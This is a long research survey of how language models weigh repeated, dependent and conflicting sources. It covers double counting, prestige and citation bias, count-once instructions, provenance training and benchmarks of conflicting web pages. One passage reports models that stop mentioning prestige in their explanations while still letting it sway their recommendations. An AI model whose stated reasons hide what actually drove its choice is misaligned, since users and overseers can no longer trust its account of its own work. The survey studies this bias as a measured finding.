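The method removed nearly four-fifths of the effect of repetition, even for kinds of source that were absent from training. But it may also teach the model to ignore real agreement between sources. After training, the model's responses to two accounts in separate tables and to two accounts above one table became more similar. That is an improvement if the model treats both arrangements as two witnesses, but not if it treats both as one. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) found that instructing a model to discount copies can also make it give less weight to evidence that isn't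 a copy.

Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates before the model reads them would have worked just as well here. This is harder with real documents, where a copied claim may be reworded or mixed with original reporting.

### Repetition in a long document

The same bias appears when the repeated claim is a single sentence in thousands of words. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (2025), Kurfalı and Östling inserted three incompatible statements into Wikipedia text of up to 5,000 words. For example, the capital of an invented country, Xaltruvia, was Dralveth in one statement, Fyrundell in another and Zequarith in the third. Each statement appeared once, twice or five times.

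When the statements were placed together at the start of an unrelated article, the odds that Llama-3.1-8B would favor a name were 63 times as high if the name appeared five times instead of once. For Qwen2.5-7B, the factor was 5.6. In Qwen2.5-32B, five appearances raised the odds less than two did, by a factor of 8 rather than 10.5. The models also favored some of the meaningless names over others. Other things being equal, the odds that Llama-3.1-8B would choose Zequarith as the capital were about a twelfth of the odds for Dralveth.

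Most replies gave no sign of a conflict. Across ten models, 82.6% named a single answer. In a trial with 50 documents, however, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the contradiction and usually declined to choose. Kurfalı and Östling then left them out of the main experiment, so its results don't show how repetition affects them. In a later test in several languages, *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that models left most conflicts unmentioned even when they weren't told to reply with only a name.

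### Would a stronger model do the same?

Schuster and colleagues measured only the probabilities of the answer letters. The models could not reason step by step or write an explanation, and written answers might have been different. In Kurfalı and Östling's experiment, probabilities and written replies gave the same name only about two-thirds of the time. Both methods showed a bias toward repetition, but its size differed greatly. For Llama-3.3-70B, five appearances multiplied the odds of a name by 2.3 when measured from probabilities, but by 138 in written replies that gave one name.

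The models also had to choose between the two tables, although two equally plausible tables with no sources give no reason to prefer either. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", the average probability of choosing it for unlabelled tables ranged from 0.2% to 59%, and was below 50% for 12 of the 13 models. Eleven models still ranked the sources in the same order. So the forced choice did not create the source preferences, but the researchers did not report the repetition test with this third option.

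Most of the models were small, and all are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Reasoning may help newer models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with a thinking mode, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, were almost immune to position bias. But repetition is a different problem, because a model can reason at length and still count three copies of one report as three independent reports.

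*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gives some evidence about a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study gave models false news reports about invented people and let them answer "true", "false" or "unsure". Phi-4, a small model, called the claim true 33% of the time after one report and 96% after three identical copies from different outlets. Gemini called it true 11% of the time after one report, 59% after three identical copies, and 100% after three reports with different wording. Three outlets printing the same text is weak evidence that three editors found it believable, which hardly justifies a rise from 11% to 59%.

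Gemini took account of a note saying that the reports were reprints of one story, while the two small models in the study ignored it. A stronger model may therefore be able to discount copies when told about them, but still be misled when it has to work out their origin itself.

### Famous papers and favored shops

Models can also favor a well-known source without any repetition. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues removed the references from the introductions of 166 machine learning papers and asked GPT-4 to supply them. The real papers it suggested had a median of 1,326 more citations than the original references. In a larger test with GPT-4o, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025) found that over 60% of the real papers the model suggested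 were among the 1% most cited in their field and year, more than twice the rate for the human authors' references.

These models were given no documents, so the results may mainly show that famous papers are easier to remember. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, put the papers in the prompt instead. They wrote 250 computer science questions and, for each one, asked eight models to recommend one of ten papers. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue, citation count and author details. The researchers then swapped the venues, citation counts and author details between prestigious and obscure papers, but kept the titles and abstracts the same.

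The swap changed 39.2% of the recommendations, but some would have changed anyway because the models ran at default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. The share of recommendations that went to top-tier papers is a better indication of the swap's effect. It fell from 52.1% when those papers had their own details to 32.5% when they had the details of obscure papers. Random variation would not produce such a consistent drop, so the details probably determined about a fifth of the recommendations or more.

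GPT-5.4 changed its recommendation least often (22.4%) and Llama 3.1 8B most often (63.2%). Giving a middling paper inflated citation counts, a better venue and more eminent authors had much less effect. Models chose these papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. The strongest models seem to stop recommending a good paper because of poor credentials more readily than they start recommending a middling one because of excellent credentials.

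A strong instruction to judge only the abstract cut the share of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%. A milder instruction made GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 change their recommendations slightly more often, by an average of 3.9 percentage points. The strong instruction also cut the share of explanations that mentioned prestige from 31.6% to 7.6%. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that models stop mentioning prestige more readily than they stop using it. The comparison is a little unfair, because no instruction can remove changes due to chance. Still, an explanation that doesn't mention prestige is poor evidence that the model ignored it.

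Preferring the more prestigious source is sometimes reasonable. An abstract shows whether a paper addresses the question but not whether its experiments were sound, and acceptance by a selective conference is some evidence that they were. The preference is harder to defend when the context already contains what the user needs to know.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. A separate model, which could not see the sources, judged how many of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then looked at pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the searching model selected exactly one of them. The searching model chose the worse result 68% of the time when that result came from a site it favored and the better one came from a site it disfavored. When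 the sites were reversed, it chose the worse result only 2% of the time.

Most of the models favored Booking.com, and half of them avoided Expedia. Relabelling the same item with a favored site's name made models more likely to select it. Supplying information missing from the search results weakened the preference, which suggests the models partly use a site's name to infer what the description leaves out.

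Models can adjust these preferences to the subject. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues attached different journal names to equivalent papers. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons for health papers but only 19% for computer vision papers. They also consistently favored journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how much a journal's recent papers are cited. Some models preferred news outlets with more followers and others preferred those with fewer, whereas the 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* all tended to favor popular accounts.

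### When popularity is good evidence

The Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, gives conditions under which a majority vote is reliable. Suppose voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability *p* of being right. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 if *p* is above one half and falls if *p* is below one half.

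For three sources that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.343+0.441=0.784$$

A majority vote of three independent sources, each right 70% of the time, is more reliable than any one of them but less reliable than a single source that is right 90% of the time. Matching that source would take a majority vote of nine such sources. If the nine were copies of one source, their unanimous answer would be right only 70% of the time.

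Independence is hard to achieve even without copying. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2019) argues that it conflicts with the other requirement, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. For example, nine newspapers might cover a factory fire separately but all rely on the same press release. Their mistakes may be independent given the press release's content. But if the press release is misleading, each newspaper is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding newspapers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The paper therefore accepts that larger groups are more reliable, but rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

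A citation count is good evidence of a paper's quality if the researchers who cited it had read it and tested or used its results, but much weaker evidence if they copied the reference from one another. References suggested by a model that favors highly cited papers are also much weaker evidence, because each one adds to the count that led the model to favor the paper, without anyone new having judged it.

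## Six reports that come from two sources

A copy of a report adds no evidence, while an equally reliable independent report adds as much as the original. Most reports fall between these extremes. Suppose two reporters interview the same witness and take their own notes. If the witness is mistaken, both stories will be wrong, but if one reporter mishears a name, the other can still get it right. *Source dependence* is the degree to which several reports share an origin and therefore its errors. *Double counting* means treating dependent reports as if they were independent.

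Kelly allowed for this by giving less weight to peers who share a teacher, but he didn't say how much less. The experiments with repeated tables didn't need a number, because the second table was an exact copy. A second story from the same witness should count for something, though less than a story from a new witness. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali created cases in which they could calculate exactly how much the second story should count.

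### What three reports from one source are worth

Each case concerns a hidden state that is either yes or no, and works as follows:

1. The prompt gives a starting probability of yes: 25%, 50% or 75%.
2. Two sources each take a reading of the state. Each reading is right with probability *a*, independently of the other.
3. Each source issues three reports. A report repeats the source's reading, except that with probability *e* it flips to the opposite answer.
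4. The model sees all six reports with their sources labelled, along with the values of *a* and *e*, and gives its probability that the state is yes.

A report is right if the reading was right and the report didn't flip, or if the reading was wrong and the report did flip. The researchers chose *a* and *e* so that every report is right 65% of the time:

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e=0.65$$

What varies is the dependence, which is the correlation between whether one report from a source is right and whether another from the same source is. At a dependence of 0, the readings are always right and each report flips 35% of the time, like reporters who hear a truthful witness but take bad notes. At a dependence of 1, the readings are right 65% of the time and the reports never flip, so a source's three reports are always identical. At 0.3, *a* is about 0.749 and *e* about 0.199. The likelihood ratio for three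 yes reports from one source is then

$$\frac{a(1-e)^3+(1-a)e^3}{(1-a)(1-e)^3+ae^3}\approx\frac{0.387}{0.135}\approx 2.87$$

One report on its own has a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. In log-odds, the three together are worth 1.702 times as much as one. The table gives each report's value in units of one independent report, and the probability of yes if we start from even odds and have no other source.

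| Dependence | Second report adds | Third report adds | All three are worth | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.65 |

Even moderate dependence makes the third report nearly worthless, but only when the reports agree. If a source reports yes twice and no once, the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio both contain the factor *e*(1 − *e*), which cancels and leaves 0.65/0.35. The three reports together then provide exactly as much evidence as a single yes report, at any dependence below 1.

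For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, a formula from Clemen and Winkler (1985) gives a similar discount. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *k* estimates are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, three estimates are worth 1.875, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. This matters for systems that run many AI agents on the same documents. Bara's *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), named after attacks in which one party poses as many, found that adding agents without adding evidence produced severe overconfidence when the system combined their reports as if they were independent. Adding independent evidence removed the problem.

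### Telling models to count each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. In Shao and colleagues' version, the model must use only the earliest report from each source.

Suppose the dependence is 0.3, the odds start even, one source reports yes three times, and the other reports yes, no, yes. The first source is worth 1.702 reports and the second is worth 1, so the correct probability is 0.84. Treating all six reports as independent gives a net of four yes reports and a probability of 0.92. The count-once rule keeps only the first report from each source, both yes, and gives 0.78. If the second source's "no" had arrived first, the rule would have given 0.50.

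The researchers gave four models 2,976 cases, each with and without the instruction. They measured error as the squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one, so an error of 0.04 corresponds to a miss of 20 percentage points. Each cell below shows the average error without the instruction, then with it.

| Model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.000 / 0.044 | 0.000 / 0.023 | 0.000 / 0.012 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
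| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 / 0.044 | 0.000 / 0.023 | 0.000 / 0.012 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.014 / 0.043 | 0.019 / 0.025 | 0.022 / 0.013 | 0.031 / 0.001 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.079 / 0.065 | 0.047 / 0.045 | 0.043 / 0.038 | 0.029 / 0.026 |

Without the instruction, Opus gave the correct probability, to within 0.001, in all but two cases, and Sol in all but one. With it, both gave the rule's answer every time. Following the rule lost no information when a source's reports were identical, but when the reports were independent, it discarded four good reports out of six. The instruction caused this loss, since both models followed it.

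Haiku did double count. At full dependence, it treated three identical reports as 2.9 independent ones. The instruction removed almost all of that error, but it tripled Haiku's error at a dependence of 0. Two older open models treated three identical reports as more than three independent ones, with Qwen2.5-32B counting them as 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B as 5.5. At full dependence, the instruction cut Qwen's error from 0.097 to 0.019 and Gemma's from 0.084 to 0.041.

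Luna had the opposite problem and repeated the starting probability in more than half of the cases. A model that always did so would have an error of about 0.075 at a dependence of 0, so Luna, with an error of 0.079, got no benefit from the six reports. The instruction helped, even though Luna matched the rule's answer in only 165 of the 744 cases at that level, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the starting probability.

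The paper's breakdown of error explains how Luna could improve while barely following the rule. If *b* is the correct probability, *f* the rule's answer and *q* the model's answer under the instruction, then on average

$$(q-b)^2=(f-b)^2+(q-f)^2+2(q-f)(f-b)$$

The first term is the rule's error. The second measures how far the model's answer differs from the rule's. The third is negative when the model departs from the rule in the direction of the correct probability. For example, if all six reports are independent and say yes, the correct probability starting from even odds is about 0.98, and the rule gives 0.78. A model that answers 0.85 departs from the rule, but its squared error is 0.017, compared with 0.040 for the rule.

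At a dependence of 0, the rule has an error of 0.044. Opus and Sol followed it exactly, so the other two terms were zero and their error was also 0.044. Luna's departures from the rule added 0.034, but they tended toward the correct probability, which subtracted about 0.013. Its total error was 0.065, down from 0.079 at the start. Luna still had the largest error of the four models, so its improvement reflects its poor starting point more than the instruction. At the other three levels of dependence, the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance.

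Much of the harm came from keeping the earliest report. Taking the majority of each source's three reports and counting it once gives an error of 0.019 at a dependence of 0 and 0.001 at 0.6. The researchers calculated this without running a model, so they don't know how well models would follow the majority rule.

They also tested a gentler note, in which they told the model that copies add nothing, that the value of other reports from one source depends on how they arose, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. For the four models in the table, the note never raised the average error by more than 0.0002, though it raised Qwen2.5-32B's error by 0.002 at a dependence of 0. But at full dependence it lowered Haiku's error by only 0.003, a tenth of the reduction from the count-once instruction. Shao and colleagues report that in *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues,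 2026), statements about sources reduced the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. That is a small loss, since 0.12 is the difference between probabilities of 50% and 53%.

Sorting the reports under a heading for each source hardly changed the average error. By contrast, *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) found that splitting or merging groups of records changed their weight even when the content stayed the same. The two results are compatible because Shao and colleagues' prompts already labelled every report with its source, so the headings added no information.

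The differences between the four models may be partly due to how much each could reason before answering. Opus and Sol ran with reasoning on, at low effort. Haiku and Luna ran with it off, although Haiku often wrote out some reasoning in its reply.

### Training a model to follow a report to its origin

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to work out which reports contain new evidence, whereas an instruction applies one rule to every case. Their prompts ask a yes-or-no question and list how often each source has been right. They also label each report as either a new observation or a repeat of an earlier one, and link each repeat to the earlier report.

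For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of both models only to give the correct probability in individual prompts. Their own method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training, also compares the model's answers across related prompts. It penalises the model in three situations:

- Its answer changes when the prompt adds only relayed reports or an irrelevant observation.
- A new observation shifts its log-odds by the wrong amount after earlier relays or other evidence.
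- Its answer changes when the same observations appear in a different order.

In one test, the prompt relayed the same evidence eight times, each time quoting the model's own latest answer. The comparison models' log-odds drifted by 1.01 for Qwen and 1.11 for Phi. An upward drift of 1 raises a probability of 80% to about 92%. The new training reduced the drift to 0.09 for Qwen and 0.12 for Phi.

A model could also avoid drift by ignoring everything after the first report. To check for this, Huang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same author reports the same answer, once as a relay and once as a new observation. The comparison version of Qwen showed only about 3% of the correct difference between the two, while the version with the new training showed 78%. For Phi, the figures were 7% and 77%. So the models had learned to use the stated origin of a report. Some of the gain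 may come from extra training material, since the new method used 13 versions of each case and the comparison used 7.

The researchers also simulated a feedback loop. The more confident the model was, the more simulated people repeated its answer back to it, up to three per round. After three rounds, the new training had reduced the various errors by 65% to 91%. The simulated people follow a fixed formula, so the result doesn't show how real users would respond.

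### Real documents do not disclose their dependence

All of these prompts told the model which reports shared a source, and Shao and colleagues' prompts also gave the exact dependence between reports. This allows a precise test but turns the task into a probability exercise. Opus and Sol's success shows that they can do the calculation, but it doesn't show that they would notice when two news stories rely on the same witness.

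In a follow-up, the researchers described the dependence only as low, moderate, high or very high, instead of giving exact figures. Opus then treated three agreeing reports at a dependence of 0.3 as worth 1.86 independent ones, and Sol as worth 1.71, close to the correct 1.70. The models apparently needed only a rough description of the dependence, but the prompt still stated how reliable each report was and which source it came from.

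Copying is common in real news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a program searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many articles had near-copies outside the sample. Most of the genuine matches the researchers examined were news agency stories, syndicated pieces, or articles shared between outlets with the same owner.

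Rewording hides a copy from this kind of search. The program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but when three language models each rewrote 200 articles, it linked none of the rewrites. Comparing names, dates and numbers worked better, because a rewrite usually keeps them while an independent report adds others. This test caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports, but it caught only 11 of 63 articles that journalists had based on a shared source. The journalists had usually added names and figures of their own, so treating their articles as copies would also be a mistake. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* found a similar weakness in a method that removes duplicates by comparing their text. The method responded strongly to wording but hardly at all to whether reports came from the same evidence.

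A clinical trial often produces several papers with different titles and text. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, used real examples, such as STRIVE and ARISE, two trials of the migraine drug erenumab. They showed GPT-5.5 a STRIVE paper, then asked which of two further papers came from an independent study. It chose the ARISE paper over a later STRIVE analysis in all ten attempts. But in separate conversations, they added only the later STRIVE analysis and asked the model to judge the combined evidence. It marked that analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts.

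The same happened with an asthma drug and a class of kidney drugs. GPT-5.5 did not make this mistake with exact repeats, so the error came from the different paper, not from repetition alone. The model had the relevant ability but didn't apply it, as in the binder example, where models identified the better observer but ignored the records.

Krishna and colleagues then gave the models study identifiers and told them to combine papers by trial. In two further sets of papers, on HIV treatment and lung cancer, this reduced GPT-5.5's mistakes from four in five attempts to none, and the model still counted papers from independent trials as additional evidence. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B still made the mistake every time. The study covers few drugs, and repeated attempts on one set of papers are weak evidence about other sets. Its main measure is also all-or-nothing, although a later analysis of the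 same trial with longer follow-up does add some evidence, as a partly dependent report does.

Telling a model that reports share an origin can also make it too sceptical. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Gemini 2.5 Pro took account of the note about reprints but overreacted to it. When "unsure" was not an option, Gemini accepted 64% of the false claims after one report and 76% after three identical ones. With the note, the rate should have returned to about 64%, but it fell to zero. Gemini also rejected every true claim about invented people that came with the same note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story, although the note indicated only that there was one source.

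### What to do when the dependence is unknown

One option is to average over the possibilities. Suppose three reports say yes, the odds start even, and the reports are equally likely to be independent or copies of one another. If each is right 65% of the time, three independent reports would all agree only about 32% of the time, whereas copies always agree. The agreement therefore raises the probability that they are copies from 50% to 76%. The probability of yes is then

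$$0.76\times 0.65+0.24\times 0.865\approx 0.70$$

This is much closer to the 0.65 for copies than to the 0.865 for independent reports. Unanimous sources deserve some suspicion when nobody knows whether they copied. A contradiction between them would rule out exact copying.

*Split the Labor* (2026) proposes moving the averaging outside the model. The language model interprets each source, and an ordinary program then adds up the log-odds, with a discount for sources in the same dependent group. This way, the model can't leave information about shared origins out of the calculation, but someone still has to choose the groups and the discounts. A fixed discount for each group would only be approximate. In Shao and colleagues' cases with a dependence of 0.3, three agreeing reports need a discount of 43%, while a source that contradicts itself needs none.

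A simpler approach is to show the model one report from each group of copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* tested this with false claims inserted into real articles. With word-for-word copies, the share of false claims that Phi-4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved about as much on false claims, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. The method works less well if the copies contain invented details, and it can't help if two outlets agree to publish the same lie without copying each other.

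Removing reports is a kind of insurance. It protects against full dependence, and the price is the evidence lost when the reports were partly independent. Whether the price is worth paying depends on how badly the model double counts without help, so Shao and colleagues recommend measuring that directly. This requires questions with known answers but no knowledge of the dependence. The model answers each question with and without the instruction, and an answer scores the squared distance between its probability and the truth, taken as 1 or 0. If the correct probability is *b* and the model says *q*, the average score is

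$$b(1-b)+(q-b)^2$$

The first part is the uncertainty that the evidence leaves, which is the same with and without the instruction. Subtracting one average score from the other therefore cancels it, and the difference shows how much closer the instruction brought the model to the correct probability, even though nobody knows that probability.

The result holds only for the model and prompt tested. When Shao and colleagues changed the answer instruction to forbid visible reasoning, Haiku gave the correct probability in 75 of 998 cases, down from 375.

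## Web pages that contradict each other

The six reports came with a stated reliability and source, but web pages rarely do, so a model has to infer why two pages disagree.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built ConflictingQA, an early test dataset drawn from real web pages. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. The model being tested reads one passage supporting yes and one supporting no, and must answer from those passages alone. A passage's win rate is how often the model gives the answer it supports, averaged over several opposing passages and both orders of presentation.

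A passage's readability had no bearing on its win rate, but how closely it matched the question did for every model except GPT-4. Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either made no difference or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate, even though the line added no evidence.

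Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and neglect qualities that people look for in a source. The first claim is convincing, but the second is weaker because the comparison with people comes from earlier studies of website credibility, not from people judging the same passages. A model that can't look up an added reference also has little reason to give it weight.

Wan and colleagues wanted yes-or-no questions with only one meaning, but some of their examples have two. When the question is whether coral snakes live in Africa, one page describes Old World coral snakes, which do, and another describes the ones in the southern United States. When the question is whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics, one page warns about erythritol and another recommends xylitol. A good reply would explain the difference, but a model limited to one word can't do so.

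### Matching the reply to the conflict

*DRAGged into Conflicts* is based on the idea that the right reply depends on why the pages disagree. Its annotators assigned each question's search results to one of five types, each calling for a different reply.

| Type | Questions | Example | Reply it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? (10 April 1912, or just April 1912) | One direct answer, with no suggestion of doubt |
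| Complementary information | 115 | Who has the biggest airport? (Saudi Arabia by area, Atlanta by passengers) | Combine the answers without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | 115 | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? (35, 37 or 38) | Give the latest answer, and perhaps mention the older ones |
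| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the false page |

Complementary and outdated answers make up about 60% of the conflicts. These conflicts are only apparent, because the pages can all be right if they differ in date, place or definition. For example, one good reply about visitors to the International Space Station gave a total of 279 people as of March 2024, then added the older totals of 258 and 244 with their dates. A bad reply presented 258 and "over 260" as a disagreement between two sources. Even the false *Prison Break* page can be explained, since it gave the day the season ended as the release date.

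The text a model receives may leave out the detail that would settle a conflict. When the researchers searched Google for when Toyota "first came", the short extracts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates were for different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a first car, so the researchers gave the models longer passages from each page.

The tests covered five models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. With an ordinary prompt, 59% to 68% of replies had the form that the type of conflict called for, according to a model judge that agreed with people 89% of the time. When a question had a single right answer, about 90% of replies included it, so the models usually found the answer even when they presented it badly.

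The researchers then had the models name the type of conflict before replying, which improved the form of the replies by an average of 9 percentage points. Naming the type and replying in a single step helped somewhat less. When the prompt supplied the annotators' label, the gain was 24 points. The models' labels were often wrong, and the best model chose the right type 65% of the time.

The next table shows the percentage of replies with the right form for Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning.

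| Type | Ordinary prompt | Model names the type first | Prompt gives the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

Naming the type of conflict raised Gemini's overall score by 8.3 points, all of it from disputed questions. These make up a quarter of the dataset, and Gemini's score on them rose by 37 points, which adds about 9 points to the total. The prompt led Gemini to describe the debate instead of taking a side. It barely helped with conflicts that a date or definition could settle, and it slightly lowered the score when there was no conflict, perhaps because looking for a disagreement makes a model more likely to report one.

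Knowing that a conflict comes from outdated pages is also not enough to resolve it. Even when the prompt gave the correct conflict type, a fifth of the replies in that row had the wrong form. The model still has to work out which figure is the latest, and some pages have no publication date.

A neutral summary is a questionable goal when research conflicts. In the fasting example, one page recommends fasting for type 2 diabetes, while another advises against it for people with diabetes in general. If the type of diabetes matters, a balanced summary would leave out what a patient most needs to know. When studies disagree, a model should check whether their findings apply in different circumstances, just as it should with the pages about airports.

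### Working with dates

Using dates to settle a conflict can take some arithmetic. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that includes a question about which university a researcher named Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. One passage describes his time at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. The other is a news item from December 2038 celebrating his 14 years at Macquarie University. He must have arrived there in about 2024, so the answer is Macquarie. Neither passage mentions 2030. Trusting the latest document would give the right answer here only by luck, and would give the wrong one if the question were about 2003.

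GPT-5 answered 68% of the questions about dates correctly, compared with 19.5% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5 did worse on the other two kinds of conflict with a single right answer, scoring 61.5% when some of the evidence was false and 43.6% when the evidence contained competing lines of reasoning.

### Two senators named Grundy

Pages can also disagree because they describe different people with the same name. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the people, places and things that share a name, to produce about 36,000 questions of this kind. One asks when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy served from 1929 to 1930. Given a passage about each, a model can reply in five ways:

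- Complete: it gives both men's full names and their dates.
- Partial: it gives Felix Grundy's name and dates but leaves out Joseph.
- Ambiguous: "Senator Grundy" served from 1829 to 1838.
- Merged: "Senator Grundy" served from 1929 to 1930 and again from 1829 to 1838.
- No answer.

Lee and colleagues consider the merged answer the worst, since it can mislead the user. Llama-2-7B gave that answer about Grundy, describing a single senator who served two terms a century apart. GPT-4 gave complete answers to 58% of questions after seeing two worked examples, about 20 percentage points more than without them. The models did much better with a single passage about one person, so the difficulty was keeping the people separate.

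A complete answer isn't always the most useful one. Someone who asks when Michael Jordan was born probably means the basketball player and doesn't want a list of everyone with that name. Lee and colleagues accept that a shorter answer may be better when one person is much more likely to be the one meant. Even then, the model can identify him in a few words, so that a user who meant the Berkeley professor would notice the mistake. The model could also ask which person the user means, as OpenAI's rules suggest when a request is unclear.

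The task becomes harder when some of the documents are false. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of documents about Michael Jordan that contain three birth years: 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for the professor, and 1998, which is false. A good reply gives the first two years with the person each belongs to and omits the third. The paper's dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 questions, with an average of 2.2 right answers and 5.5 documents per question, and some of the documents are false or irrelevant. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one.

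Wang and colleagues also propose a method in which copies of a model debate:

1. Each copy reads one document and answers from it alone.
2. An aggregator, which is another copy, reads these answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation.
3. The first copies read the joint answer, and each may keep or revise its own.
4. The debate ends when no copy changes its answer, or after three rounds.

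The table shows the percentage of correct replies when a model read all the documents in one prompt, and the percentage when copies of it debated. The first two columns come from existing datasets with only one kind of conflict.

| Model | Shared names only | False documents only | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2 / 58.2 | 27.3 / 43.1 | 32.6 / 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.2 / 52.7 | 38.5 / 57.7 | 20.6 / 26.4 |
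| GPT-4o mini | 51.5 / 63.0 | 21.0 / 38.5 | 25.0 / 28.0 |

Debate helped a lot with false documents and usually with shared names, but only a little when the two occurred together. This makes sense because a model should keep an answer that only one document supports if that document is about another person with the same name, but drop it if the document is false. The repeated rounds also seem to matter less than the name "debate" suggests. With the aggregator in place, using three rounds instead of one raised Llama's score on false documents by 5.3 points.

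In a separate test, every document was true and each question had two right answers. One document supported the first answer, and one, two or three supported the second. As the number supporting the second answer rose, the score with a single prompt fell by up to 8%. Wang and colleagues think the model increasingly left out the less common answer. The number of pages about a person shows how famous they are, but it is no evidence against a page about someone else. The debate was less sensitive to the imbalance, perhaps because each copy of the model first answers without access to the other documents.

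Wang and colleagues also took two right answers, each supported by one document, and added up to three documents that supported the same false answer. Scores with a single prompt fell by 46%. Debate scored higher but also got worse. These results are harder to interpret because a careful reader with no outside knowledge might also do badly when three documents support the false answer and only one supports each right answer. To reject the false answer, a model must remember the facts or notice that someone has swapped a name in the text.

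### Finding the answers and the reasons

To explain why web pages disagree, a model needs their reasons as well as their answers. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) scores answers and reasons separately. Its dataset, ConfRAG, has 1,814 questions with an average of 9.58 web pages each, and the pages explicitly contradict each other on 57.2% of the questions. The researchers chose questions likely to divide opinion, so this percentage doesn't show how often pages contradict each other in ordinary searches.

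One question is whether to avoid dairy during a cold. One page advises avoiding it because a protein in milk can increase mucus. Two others say this is unnecessary because milk can soothe a sore throat and its texture only feels like mucus. The model is given five pages and told how many different answers they contain. It must group the pages by answer, state each answer and list the reasons for it. A perfect score in the table is 1. Five volunteers did the same task for 150 questions.

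| | Grouping pages | Answers found | Reasons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.157 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.459 | 0.362 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.161 | 0.276 | 0.071 |
| People | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.275 |

The scores in the last column are low partly because of the marking. A program looks for particular keywords, so it can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, and a reason gets credit only if the program has recognised the answer it belongs to. Even people scored just 0.275, so comparing the models with people is more informative than looking at the scores alone. GPT-4.1 came fairly close to people on answers but got little more than half their score on reasons.

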